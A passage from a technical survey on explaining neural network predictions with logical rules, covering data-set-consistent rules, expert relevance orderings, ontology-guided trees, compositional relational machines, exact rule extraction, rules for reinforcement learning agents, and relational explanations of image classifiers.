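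Rudin and Shaposhnik accept a rule only if, for every example in the data set that satisfies its conditions, the model predicted the same class as the rule. A typical result would be that all 500 people with a credit history of less than five years were predicted to default. The rule doesn't cover people with longer histories, who may also have been predicted to default. Among the rules that pass, Rudin and Shaposhnik prefer those with few conditions and high support, meaning that many examples satisfy them.

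If the six trains from the earlier example are the whole data set, "short" fails because the network predicts West for train 100. "Short and closed" and "short and long" both pass, each with a support of 3. Adding the third condition to either reduces the support to 2. The one-way requirement rejects one of the three rules that tied on fidelity.

It is also easier to meet than local consistency. If a rule may mention absent features, it can list every feature value of the example, and then only identical examples satisfy it. A model gives identical examples the same class, so a consistent rule always exists, but finding a short one is difficult.

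Rudin and Shaposhnik treat this as a set cover problem, which means picking the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The items are the examples that the model puts in another class, and each condition stands for the set of examples it excludes. To explain the train 111, the rule must exclude 100 and 011. Only "short" excludes 011, while "closed" and "long" each exclude 100, so the shortest rules have two conditions. Set cover is NP-hard, but standard solvers work well on problems of this size.

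The test data were 9,871 applications for home equity credit, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The rules had fewer than three conditions on average, and the solver typically found the shortest rule in under 15 seconds. A rule applied to 778 applicants on average, although a tenth of the rules applied to 17 or fewer. The test covered eight kinds of model, none of them neural networks, but the method uses only a model's predictions, so it would work the same way for a network.

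If the rule doesn't have to be the shortest possible, no solver is necessary. Marques-Silva and colleagues start with all the features of the example and go through them one by one, dropping each feature unless the rule would then match an example from another class. For the train 111, dropping "short" would make the rule match 011, so it stays. "Closed" can be dropped, because "long" still excludes 100. "Long" must then stay, and the result is "short and long". The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the table. Considering the features in another order could give "short and closed" instead.

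A rule that allows no exceptions can have few supporting examples. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement so that rules can cover more of the data.

Two rules can also contradict each other even though each holds throughout a data set. Suppose the data set has only two trains. The network classifies one, which has neither a closed car nor a long car, as westbound, and the other, which has both, as eastbound. "No long car, therefore West" and "a closed car, therefore East" both hold for this data. But a new train with a closed car and no long car satisfies both rules, which give it opposite classes. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that if a method always returns an explanation and builds it from the example's own feature values, it must either include unnecessary conditions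 or sometimes produce contradictory rules.

### Beyond the data set

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that a rule that is consistent across the data set is as good as one proved for all inputs, but only under the artificial assumption that no examples exist outside the data set.

New examples can contradict the rule. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with four true-or-false features, so there are 16 possible inputs. A sample of seven inputs supports two minimal rules for one prediction. Across all 16, one rule still holds, but the other has exceptions and needs a second condition.

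On real data, most rules fail in this way. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, tested the set cover method on 10,000 people from Adult, a standard data set of census records, with a decision tree as the model. Among the possible combinations of feature values, 97.4% of its rules had exceptions, as did about 87% of the rules from Anchors. Some of those combinations may describe people who could not exist, so the share of rules with realistic exceptions could be lower.

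Geng and colleagues also ran a test on a model that was itself a simple rule, so they knew the right answer. When that rule had six conditions, only 1.3% of the set cover rules held for all inputs. The method often left out necessary conditions because no example in the data set showed that they were needed. A rule can therefore be short because of gaps in the data rather than because the model is simple.

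They address this by searching for exceptions directly. In one of their algorithms, a program called GeCo holds the features in the rule fixed and varies the others until the model's answer changes. If it succeeds, the algorithm adds to the rule the features that GeCo changed, then repeats the search until GeCo finds no more exceptions. Checking every combination would be infeasible. For a rule that fixes 10 of the 34 features in their Yelp data, it would take N²⁴ queries if each feature had N possible values.

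With decision trees, GeCo found no exceptions to any of the rules this produced. With neural networks, some rules still had exceptions because GeCo sometimes misses ones that exist. Depending on the algorithm, this affected 1% or 9% of the rules for the FICO network and 16% or 23% of those for a ten-layer network on the Yelp data. Guaranteeing that a rule has no exceptions requires a proof that covers every input.

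## Choosing between equally faithful rules with expert knowledge

In the example with six trains, the rules "short", "short and closed" and "short and long" each agree with the network on five trains, so they tie on fidelity. Srinivasan and colleagues break such ties with a domain expert's ranking of the background relations.

### Fidelity first, then relevance

The idea comes from Bayes' rule, which weighs how well a hypothesis fits the data against how probable it was beforehand. For a rule H, background knowledge B and data D (here the neighbours and the network's predictions for them), it gives

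log P(H | D, B) = log P(D | H, B) + log P(H | B) + constant

P(H | B) is the prior, the probability of the rule before seeing the data. A common choice is 2^(−|H|), where |H| is the size of the rule. If size means the number of conditions, "short" has a prior of 1/2 and the other two rules have 1/4 each, so "short" would be chosen. This prior favours shorter rules even when a longer one uses terms that an expert would consider more important. Srinivasan and colleagues saw no obvious way to turn an expert's opinion into a probability for every rule, so their method uses only the expert's ranking of the relations.

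The method labels each rule with its fidelity and its relevance. It prefers the rule with higher fidelity and uses relevance only to break ties. Srinivasan and colleagues also considered preferring a rule only if it was at least as good on both measures, but that usually leaves many pairs of rules in which neither is preferred.

### Measuring the relevance of a rule

The expert assigns each background relation to a level, and the levels form the relevance ordering. For the cancer data, Ross King put atoms and bonds at level 1, functional groups and rings at level 2, known warning signs of carcinogenicity at level 3, and genetic test results at level 4. The Alzheimer's drug data has only two levels, with the positions of the attached groups at the lower level and properties such as the groups' size and polarity at the higher one.

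A single feature may combine relations from different levels, so its relevance is an interval [l, h] from the lowest level it uses to the highest. The feature from the cancer example that requires both a certain ring and a positive Ames test has the interval [2, 4]. The interval of a rule runs from the lowest level in any of its features to the highest. One interval ranks at least as high as another if both of its ends do:

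[a, b] ≤ [c, d] if a ≤ c and b ≤ d

Some pairs have no order. [1, 4] has the higher top and [2, 3] the higher bottom, so neither ranks above the other.

Suppose an expert on trains puts "long" at level 1 and "short" and "closed" at level 2.

| Conditions for East | Fidelity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| short | 5/6 | [2, 2] |
| short, closed | 5/6 | [2, 2] |
| short, long | 5/6 | [1, 2] |
| closed | 4/6 | [2, 2] |

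"Short and long" now ranks below the two rules it had tied with, because its interval starts lower. It still ranks above "closed", which is more relevant but less faithful. "Short" and "short and closed" remain tied because the ordering does not depend on rule length.

An expert who believes that short, closed cars are especially important can define "has a car that is short and closed" as a single relation and give it the top level. Rules that use this relation would then win ties. This helps only for trains with such a car, and the expert has to think of the combination in advance.

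King told Srinivasan and colleagues that he found hypotheses more probable when they used more relevant knowledge and when their parts were related. He complained of rules that "mix apples and oranges together". Intervals capture some of this mixing, because adding one atom-level condition to a rule made up of genetic tests lowers the bottom of its interval. But they don't show whether two conditions at the same level are related.

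The ordering can also favour rules with unnecessary conditions. A rule with only atom-level conditions has the interval [1, 1]. Adding a genetic test result changes this to [1, 4], which ranks higher. If every neighbour has the same test result, the extra condition leaves fidelity unchanged, so the longer rule is chosen. A toxicologist might then take the test result as a reason for the prediction, although it does not separate the neighbours that the network classifies differently.

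### Grouping the conditions

Srinivasan and colleagues also change how a rule is laid out. Take a rule with four conditions, two of them at level 2 ("short" and "closed") and two at level 1 ("a car with three wheels" and "a car with a triangular load"):

Class(x, East) ← Short_Car(x), Closed_Car(x), Three_Wheels(x), Triangle_Load(x)

An operation called folding replaces some of the conditions with a newly invented feature, and adds a clause that defines it:

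Class(x, East) ← G1(x), G2(x)

G1(x) ← Short_Car(x), Closed_Car(x)

G2(x) ← Three_Wheels(x), Triangle_Load(x)

Srinivasan and colleagues call the result a structured explanation. Replacing G1 and G2 with their definitions gives back the original rule. Each invented feature has only one definition, so the two versions cover the same trains and have the same fidelity.

Their relevance can differ, because a structured explanation has an interval for each group. The flat rule has the single interval [1, 2]. The grouped version has [2, 2] for the short and closed cars and [1, 1] for the wheels and load. To compare sets of intervals, the method uses this definition:

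S ≤ S′ if every interval in S has at least one interval in S′ that ranks as high or higher

The grouped version ranks above the flat rule because [2, 2] ranks above [1, 2], and the flat rule has no interval that high. Pairing "closed" with "three wheels" and "short" with "triangular load" would not improve on the flat rule, since both groups would have the interval [1, 2].

Because grouping doesn't change fidelity, the program can work in two stages. It first finds the most faithful flat rules, then looks for groupings that raise their relevance. In the experiments, it considered only two groups. It started one with the most relevant condition and added others as long as the group's relevance stayed above that of the flat rule. The remaining conditions went into the second group.

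The program doesn't name the groups. A chemist who sees "G1" has to work out what its conditions have in common, if anything.

### The cancer compound again

The five-condition rule for the compound from the cancer tests matches the network's predictions for that compound and all its neighbours.

| Condition | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A hydrogen atom of type 3 with a charge of at least 0.115 | [1, 1] |
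| A carbon atom of type 22 with a charge of at least −0.111 | [1, 1] |
| A non-aromatic six-membered ring with an atom other than carbon, and a positive Ames test | [2, 4] |
| A negative salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | [4, 4] |
| A negative test for chromosome aberrations, and positive tests for mouse lymphoma and for exchanges between sister chromatids | [4, 4] |

The flat rule has the interval [1, 4]. Srinivasan and colleagues list three ways to regroup it. The more relevant group can contain the last condition alone, the salmonella condition alone, or both. Each version has the intervals [1, 4] and [4, 4], so all three rank above the flat rule and tie with one another. Although the ordering can't separate them, a toxicologist would probably prefer the version that keeps both conditions together, because the other two leave a set of genetic tests among the atomic charges.

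The rule has high relevance but still isn't easy to interpret. The Ames test uses salmonella bacteria, so a toxicologist would want to know how the compound can be positive on one and negative on the other.

### How often relevance decided

For each data set, Srinivasan and colleagues counted how often the relevance ordering led to a better-ranked explanation than fidelity alone. The table gives these shares for neighbours that differ in at most 5 features. The last column shows how often the program chose a structured explanation, with limits of 5 and 10 features.

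| Data set | Relevance levels | Average number of neighbours | Choices affected by relevance | Structured explanations (5 / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Canc330 | 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.36 |
| Amine | 2 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Choline | 2 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Scop | 2 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Toxic | 2 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DssTox | 1 | 19 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

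(For Mut188, Srinivasan and colleagues count four levels in their discussion but list five.)

They conjecture that relevance matters more when the expert distinguishes more levels. The zero for DssTox follows from the definitions, since with one level every rule has the same relevance. The rest of the pattern could have another explanation, because Mut188 and Canc330 also have the fewest neighbours and the most features. More rules should therefore tie on them, which gives a ranking more ties to break. Seven data sets are too few to separate the two effects. Rerunning the method on Canc330 with some of King's levels merged would be a more direct test.

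Structured explanations were rare because most rules were too short to group. Dividing a rule's conditions into two groups only renames them unless there are at least three, and the average rule had one to three conditions when the limit was 5 features. On Canc330, raising the limit to 10 increased the average from one condition to three, and the program then chose a structured explanation for about a third of the compounds.

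These figures show that an expert's ranking often changes the rule a user sees, but not that the new rule is easier to understand. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the comparison for later work. Their only evidence is that the domain expert correctly identified the cancer compound's class from its rule, but with only two classes, a guess would be right half the time.

### Relevant, plausible or understandable

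In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish three qualities that people often confuse. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable, because it conflicts with what people know about weather.

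King's ranking is closest to justifiability. It favours rules that use terms toxicologists already consider important, and Srinivasan and colleagues hope that it also removes some non-causal rules. It does not measure whether people can apply those rules correctly.

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility by showing 390 people pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. In nearly 3,000 judgments, they found no preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four domains people leaned towards the longer ones. For the train rules that are still tied, the study therefore gives no reason to think users would find "short" more convincing than "short and closed" because it is shorter. Fürnkranz and colleagues also warn that the relevance of a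 rule's conditions doesn't always influence people's preferences as one would expect. The participants were deliberately not experts, though, and a toxicologist may judge a rule about toxicity differently.

### Trepan Reloaded

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested how well people understand explanations extracted from neural networks. Their algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, modifies TREPAN, which grows one decision tree to explain a whole network. At each branch, TREPAN generally chooses the feature with the highest information gain, a measure of how well a feature separates the classes the network assigns. Trepan Reloaded reduces this gain for specialised concepts, assuming that people understand general ones more easily.

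It measures how specialised a feature X is by its information content in an ontology T:

IC(X) = 1 − log |subConcepts(X)| / log |sub(T)|

Here sub(T) is the set of all concepts that occur in the ontology's statements, and subConcepts(X) contains X and the concepts below it. The adjusted gain is

IG′(X) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X)

In a small example ontology about loans, sub(T) has 13 members. "Loan applicant" has two subconcepts, itself and the empty concept. Its information content is 1 − log 2 / log 13, or about 0.73, so it keeps 27% of its gain. "Entity" has 12 subconcepts and keeps nearly all of its gain.

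A feature that is missing from the ontology has an adjusted gain of zero, so it can't appear in the tree. One of the loan trees left out the applicant's credit history and education for this reason, and would do so even if the network relied on them. Even so, average fidelity fell only from about 89% to 88% for a network that predicted heart disease, and stayed near 93% for one that predicted loan decisions. Trepan Reloaded gives up some fidelity to use more general terms, which the dictionary ordering never does. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the true classes, fell slightly in both cases, but Llugiqi (2022) paired seven medical data sets with existing ontologies and found that measures taken from the ontologies moderately improved accuracy in most domains, particularly for trees extracted from networks.

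Confalonieri and colleagues extracted six trees from each of their two networks, in three sizes, with and without the ontology. They then gave 63 people four tasks, without telling them which trees used the ontology. Three of the tasks were to classify a case, decide whether a statement was true according to the tree, and say what someone could do to change the outcome.

| Task | Correct answers (TREPAN / Trepan Reloaded) | Average time (TREPAN / Trepan Reloaded) |
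|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% / 94% | 43 s / 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% / 90% | 28 s / 21 s |
| Find an action that changes the outcome | 49% / 67% | 117 s / 58 s |

People were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. In the fourth task, they saw trees of the same size side by side and again preferred the ones built with the ontology. The ontology-based trees were slightly simpler, but their advantage remained after Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for this difference.

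The gains are large, but they come from only six pairs of trees, so some may be due to quirks of those trees rather than to the ontology. The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a PhD, and 47 already had some familiarity with decision trees. The questions also tested whether people understood the tree, not the network, so someone could correctly read from a tree that education makes no difference to a loan decision and still be wrong about a network that uses education.

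The results also do not carry over directly to King's ranking, because Trepan Reloaded gives priority to general concepts, while King put the results of particular genetic tests above broad structural classes such as rings. A ranking by importance to the task may favour terms that only a specialist understands.

### Rules that help people and rules that don't

Outside neural networks, ILP researchers have long tested comprehension against a standard Donald Michie set in 1988. It requires an "ultra-strong" learner to explain what it has learned well enough that people perform better than they do after studying the examples themselves. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Muggleton and colleagues first met this standard in 2018. Their participants couldn't reliably infer a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition learned by an ILP system to new cases.

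In later experiments that taught people simple games, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) found that learned rules made comprehension worse when they left people too much to search through and offered no shortcuts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people did better when they were taught concepts in order of increasing complexity. This gives some support to building a long rule from smaller groups, as long as each group is a concept people can learn.

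In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways of simplifying a logical explanation. One removes conditions that make no difference among the cases considered, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. The other merges values that lead to the same result, so that "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud". Participants saw two explained examples each of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, then classified six new cases of each without explanations. The analysis covered 99 people in four groups. One group saw full explanations, two groups each saw a different simplification, and the fourth saw both.

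Merging values improved accuracy, with or without removal, but removal alone did not improve it. People who saw both simplifications answered faster than those who saw full explanations or merged values alone. Confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is modest, with an overall p-value of 0.049 and only 15 to 19 people in three of the four groups.

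The result on removal conflicts with the relevance ordering. Saribatur and colleagues would remove a condition such as a genetic test result that all neighbours share, yet the ordering can prefer a rule because it contains a genetic test result. Their result on merging applies less to structured explanations, because merging combines alternatives, any one of which is enough, whereas folding groups conditions that must all hold.

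Asking people whether they understand an explanation is easier than testing whether they do, but less informative. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), for each of two examples, nine of 12 people said the explanation made sense without rereading. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand. Neither result shows that people could use the rules correctly on new cases.

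In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) show that explanations can be rated highly without improving people's performance. They used ILP to learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, then had language models explain it in plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the generated explanations above templates that experts had written for earlier studies. But among 144 people, neither the generated explanations nor short ones written by experts led to significantly better choices than studying the examples alone, whether on circuits or on two related problems. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the short expert explanations did improve performance on circuits, while the generated ones did not. Ai and colleagues attribute this difference to length and focus, since the experts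 stated the core decision rule briefly and the language models wrote much more.

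## Explaining a whole model with rules learned from its outputs

A chemist who wants explanations for a thousand compounds would have to fit a thousand local rules, some of which might contradict each other. The alternative is to train one readable model on the network's outputs for the whole data set and take every explanation from it. TREPAN does this with a decision tree, and *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* does it with a compositional relational machine (CRM), a neural network in which every node has its own logical definition.

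### A network built from clauses

A CRM starts from simple relational features. Roughly, a feature is simple if its conditions lead to a single final one. "Has a short car" and "has a closed car" both qualify:

F1(x) ← Has_Car(x, y), Short(y)

F2(x) ← Has_Car(x, y), Closed(y)

Two operators build more complex features from these. One joins two features and keeps their cars separate:

F3(x) ← Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Has_Car(x, z), Closed(z)

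F3 is true of any train with a short car and a closed car, whether or not they are the same car. The other operator takes a single feature and makes two of its variables equal:

F4(x) ← Has_Car(x, y), Short(y), Has_Car(x, z), Closed(z), y = z

Now y and z must be the same car, so F4 means "has a car that is short and closed". These two operators are enough to derive every feature the mode language allows, so nobody has to think of the useful combinations in advance.

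Each feature becomes a node. F1 and F2 are inputs to the network, F3 is connected to both of them, and F4 is connected to F3. Each node has a clause, which is true or false of a given train, and an activation, a number that depends on learned weights. A program randomly chooses which features to combine, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Training changes how much each node counts towards a prediction but doesn't change its clause.

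This gives the hidden nodes definitions, which they lack in a deep relational machine. But the network can only use combinations that the program happened to draw. A thousand simple features can form 499,500 pairs, even before any variables are made equal.

### From a node to an explanation

An explanation starts from a node that contributes strongly to the predicted class. The explanation graph consists of that node and all the nodes below it that were used to build its clause. For an eastbound train, the graph might have F4 at the top, F3 below it, and F1 and F2 at the bottom. It shows both the final clause and the steps that led to it. The structured explanations of Srinivasan and colleagues look similar, but a program groups their conditions after finding the rule, whereas the steps in an explanation graph are part of the network that made the prediction.

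The clause only partly explains even the CRM's own predictions. The CRM weighs many nodes against each other, so F4 could contribute more to "East" than any other node and still be true of some trains that the CRM classifies as westbound.

To explain a black box, researchers train the CRM on the black box's outputs instead of the true classes. They then run both models on each new example and give the user the CRM's explanation only if the two predict the same class.

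*Composition of Relational Features* evaluates this with two scores. Predictive fidelity is the share of examples on which the CRM and the black box agree, which is also the share that receive an explanation. Explanatory fidelity is the share on which the CRM's explanation matches the correct one, so calculating it requires knowing the correct explanation.

### Faulty explanations of chess positions

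The results, from 2022 and 2023, include scores for two synthetic problems with known rules. On the trains problem, predictive fidelity and explanatory fidelity were both 1.0. On the chess problem, predictive fidelity was again 1.0, but explanatory fidelity was 0.9.

The chess problem covers endgames in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. The task is to recognise positions that are illegal when it is White's turn, for example because the black king is already in check or the kings are next to each other. Of 10,000 positions, 1,044 received a faulty explanation, of 19 kinds in all, although the CRM had predicted the right class for all 1,044.

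Many of the faults come from one definition in the background knowledge. It counts two files (the columns of the board) as adjacent if they are next to each other or identical, and does the same for ranks (the rows). This was intentional, and it makes it easier to describe kings that stand too close together. Two such kings may share a file or a rank, so "adjacent files and adjacent ranks" covers every case only if identical files and ranks count as adjacent.

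The same definition causes trouble for the rook. Suppose the rook gives check from the black king's own file. The correct reason is that the files are identical, but the condition "adjacent files" is also true, so a clause that uses it will look relevant. Applied to other positions, that clause would classify a position as illegal even when the rook is one file away from the king and gives no check.

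Testing the CRM's predictions would not have exposed these errors, since all the predictions were correct. The errors were found because the rules of chess are known. For most networks that people want to explain, there are no known rules to check an explanation against.

### Cancer drugs and the choice among three CRMs

The main test used ten of the data sets from the US National Cancer Institute, with a graph neural network as the black box. The CRMs matched the network's predictions for 81% of compounds on average, compared with 66% for always guessing the more common class. This still leaves about one compound in five without an explanation. On two data sets, DLD_1 and DMS_114, the CRM matched the network less often than the majority guess did.

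Always guessing the majority class matches the network on most compounds without using any chemistry, so agreement on a single compound is weak evidence that the CRM has found what the network relies on. Explanatory fidelity would be stronger evidence, but nobody knows the correct explanations for these compounds.

Returning no explanation when the models disagree avoids giving a misleading one, but it also excludes some of the cases a chemist might most want to understand. If the network's predictions for some compounds rely on something the chemical vocabulary can't express, a CRM is likely to fail to match those predictions.

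Since the structure of a CRM is random, training several gives different models. One can explain a prediction with whichever model gives the same output as the black box. In one test, using three CRMs instead of one raised the share of predictions with an explanation from 0.75 to 0.85.

This gain is less impressive than it looks because there are only two classes, so whenever the three CRMs disagree, at least one must match the network. The user is left without an explanation only when all three differ from the network. Choosing among three independent random guesses would give a match 87.5% of the time, though the CRMs are far better than random guessing. Choosing a CRM because its prediction matches also doesn't test its reasons, and the chess results show that a CRM can predict every class correctly but give the wrong reasons for a tenth of its predictions.

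### Background knowledge that shortens exact rules

The CRM only approximates the black box. For small networks, one can extract rules that reproduce the network exactly, and background knowledge can make them shorter. Labaf, Hitzler and Evans (2017), in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, work out when this is possible.

The method first applies a threshold to every input and output of the network, so that each is either true or false. It also assumes that the network is monotone, which means that making more inputs true never makes an output false. Under this assumption, exactly one non-redundant set of rules matches the network on every input. The method finds this set by going through all combinations of true inputs, from the smallest to the largest. Whenever an output is true and no rule found so far accounts for it, the method adds a new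 rule.

Suppose the rules for a network that decides what to harvest are:

Apple ∧ Ripe → Harvest

Banana ∧ Ripe → Harvest

If the background knowledge states that apples and bananas are fruit, one rule can replace both:

Fruit ∧ Ripe → Harvest

Labaf and colleagues accept the shorter version only if, together with the background knowledge, it gives the same outputs as the original rules for every possible input. If the network also had an input for pears and did not harvest ripe ones, "fruit" would be too general and the replacement would fail. In a larger example, they reduce eight rules to four.

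The background knowledge must not mention the network's outputs, because it could then determine those outputs without the extracted rules. It also must not derive one of the network's inputs from another. If "apple" and "fruit" were both inputs, the network could receive an example with "apple" true and "fruit" false, and background knowledge that apples are fruit would change "fruit" to true before any extracted rule applied.

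Adding background knowledge can leave more than one correct set of rules. Suppose the background knowledge also states that ripe apples and ripe bananas are edible. "Edible → Harvest" and "Fruit ∧ Ripe → Harvest" then both match the network on every input, so further testing can't decide between them. The number of alternatives can grow exponentially. If a rule has ten conditions and the background knowledge offers two broader terms for each, there are at least 1,024 equally exact versions. A user would need some other reason to choose, such as an expert's ranking of the terms.

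Even if a rule matches the network's output on every input, this doesn't show that the network uses the concept in the rule. The network may have no internal representation of "fruit" or "edible".

The method is also impractical for most networks. Twenty inputs already have more than a million combinations, and deep relational machines have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Most networks are not monotone either. If a network selects ripe apples for harvest unless they are diseased, its rules need the word "not", which this method excludes. Labaf and colleagues describe their results as a foundation for later work and do not expect them to be directly useful in practice.

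For larger networks, researchers still settle for approximation. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie fit a decision tree to a network that classifies breast tumours from measurements such as the mean radius, and then turn the tree into rules. They point out that only the conversion to rules is exact. The network was 94% accurate, and the 14 extracted rules were 89% accurate when compiled into a new model. Removing three rules raised the accuracy to 92%, and the smallest set they report, with four rules, also reaches 92%.

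A doctor might well prefer the four rules to the network. The rules are harder to judge as an explanation of the network, because Alsowail and colleagues chose which rules to remove by their effect on accuracy. When the network misdiagnoses a tumour, a rule set that repeats the mistake describes the network better than one that diagnoses the tumour correctly.

### Rules for agents that act

Recent work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The network to be explained is the agent's policy, which selects an action for each situation. An ILP system can treat each situation and the action the agent took as an example.

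In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. They defined a small vocabulary that included terms for what the agent is carrying and for the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and other agents. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, then searched for the shortest set of rules that fitted the recorded behaviour. One rule is to move forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another is to turn right if the agent is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is to the east.

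These rules look sensible, but they account for only a minority of the agents' actions. Veronese and colleagues measure this with the activation rate, the share of the agents' actions that the rules also derive in the same situation. The rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end.

The activation rate is also more lenient than fidelity. It checks the rules for an action only when the agent takes that action, so a rule to load a shelf in every situation would score 100% for loading. Fidelity would count as errors all the times the agent did something else.

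The rules were most reliable for loading and unloading. When Veronese and colleagues tested them in larger warehouses, the activation rate for that action stayed fairly high, while the rates for movement fell. The researchers suggest that movement is harder to capture because different moves can have the same result, such as three left turns and one right turn. The vocabulary may also contribute. It has no term for the direction the agent is facing, so unless "north" means straight ahead, no rule can express whether moving forward brings the agent closer to the shelf.

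In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turned policies into programs that can perform the task themselves, using an approach modelled on FOIL, an early ILP algorithm. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door on an 8×8 grid. A nine-clause program written in terms of objects and directions also worked on 6×6 and 16×16 grids, where it earned average returns of 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that used the coordinates of each cell did as well as the program on the original grid but earned no return on the others.

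Relations gave no such advantage when the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the input is four numbers and there are no objects for a clause to relate. The logic program never beat an ordinary decision tree in fifteen runs. Garrido-Merchán proves that when the boundary between two actions runs diagonally across the input space, the number of threshold rules needed to follow it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Thrun had run into much the same problem with the robot arm.

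In a smaller key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán could compare the program with the network in all 16,944 reachable situations and calculate how much reward the program loses by disagreeing with the network. For an agent, this loss matters more than the number of disagreements, because choosing a different but equally good route loses no reward, while one wrong move at the door may lose all of it.

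A general bound on this loss turned out to be useless. It is

2R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ε is the share of disagreements, weighted by how often the network's policy reaches each situation, and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a disagreement rate of just 1% gives a bound of 200 R_max, the largest difference that could exist between any two policies. Garrido-Merchán therefore added up how much the network's action was worth in each situation where the program chose differently. The resulting bound was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

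The last stage of the method edits the program and keeps any change that increases its reward. The edited program outperformed the network in all fifteen runs where the network had received only limited training. The program can get more reward than the network only by acting differently, so the improvement makes it a less faithful explanation of the network.

### What a whole-model rule set adds to a local rule

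The main advantage of a whole-model rule set is that the same rules apply to every case. An analyst can check them for contradictions, compare the explanations of two compounds, and predict what the network will do with a third. Local rules allow none of this unless their neighbourhoods overlap. Whole-model rules sometimes contradict each other too, but the contradictions are easier to find because all the rules are in one place. *LogicXGNN* (2025), which extracts rules from graph neural networks, found that an earlier method often produced conflicting rules.

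The usual guarantee for such a set is an average over many compounds. Running the CRM and the network on one compound shows whether their predictions agree, but not whether the clause in the explanation also holds for similar compounds. Srinivasan and colleagues do test their local rules on similar compounds, though sometimes on very few.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) presents a method for explaining simplified graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The method first finds explanations for single nodes, each guaranteed to be sufficient for the network's prediction. It then learns one set of rules for the whole graph from these explanations, but the combined rules no longer have that guarantee.

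The rules are still a good approximation of the network. On Cora, a standard citation data set, 77 rules agreed with the network on 90.7% of nodes, compared with 78.6% for 318 rules from *LogicXGNN*. On the larger PubMed data set, 31 rules agreed with it on 99.9%. That may be enough for an overview of the network, but someone whose own case depends on a prediction would do better with the explanation for that single node, because only that explanation comes with a proof.

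## Finding symbols in images so that rules can be learned

Datasets of trains list each train's cars, and datasets of molecules list each molecule's atoms, but a photograph has no list of its parts. A typical image classifier takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, and none of these 150,528 numbers stands for "nose" or "above". An ILP system needs predicates, which are properties and relations that are true or false of particular things, so a program must first find the things in the image.

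The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, which avoids this problem by colouring each pixel according to how much it contributed to the prediction. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, describe what such a map leaves out. It can highlight an eye but can't show that the eye matters because it is wide open. If it highlights a green block and a blue block, the user can't tell whether both just had to be present or the green one had to be on top of the blue one. A heat map also can't mark an absence. If a classifier decides that someone is not a terrorist because they aren't holding a weapon, the map can only highlight whatever they are holding instead, such as a flower. Clauses can express such properties, relations and absences, once there are predicates to build them from.

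### Swapping cells in an image

Rabold and colleagues propose LIME-Aleph, which combines LIME with the ILP system Aleph. They tested it on artificial 32 × 32 pixel images of coloured squares on a red background. A small network learned to recognise, with 93% accuracy, images in which a green square is to the left of a blue one.

To explain the network's answer for one image, the program divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid of cells. LIME scores the cells, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. Rabold and colleagues set the number to three, enough for the two squares and one piece of background. The program names each cell's colour by finding the closest match in a list. It then works out which of six relations hold between the cells: left of, right of, top of, bottom of, on and under. Only "on" and "under" require the cells to touch.

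Next, for each relation, the program swaps the two cells in the image, updates the relations that have changed, and runs the network on the result. The new image becomes a positive example if the network's score for the class is at least 0.8, and a negative example otherwise. The original image is always a positive example. Finally, Aleph learns a clause from these examples.

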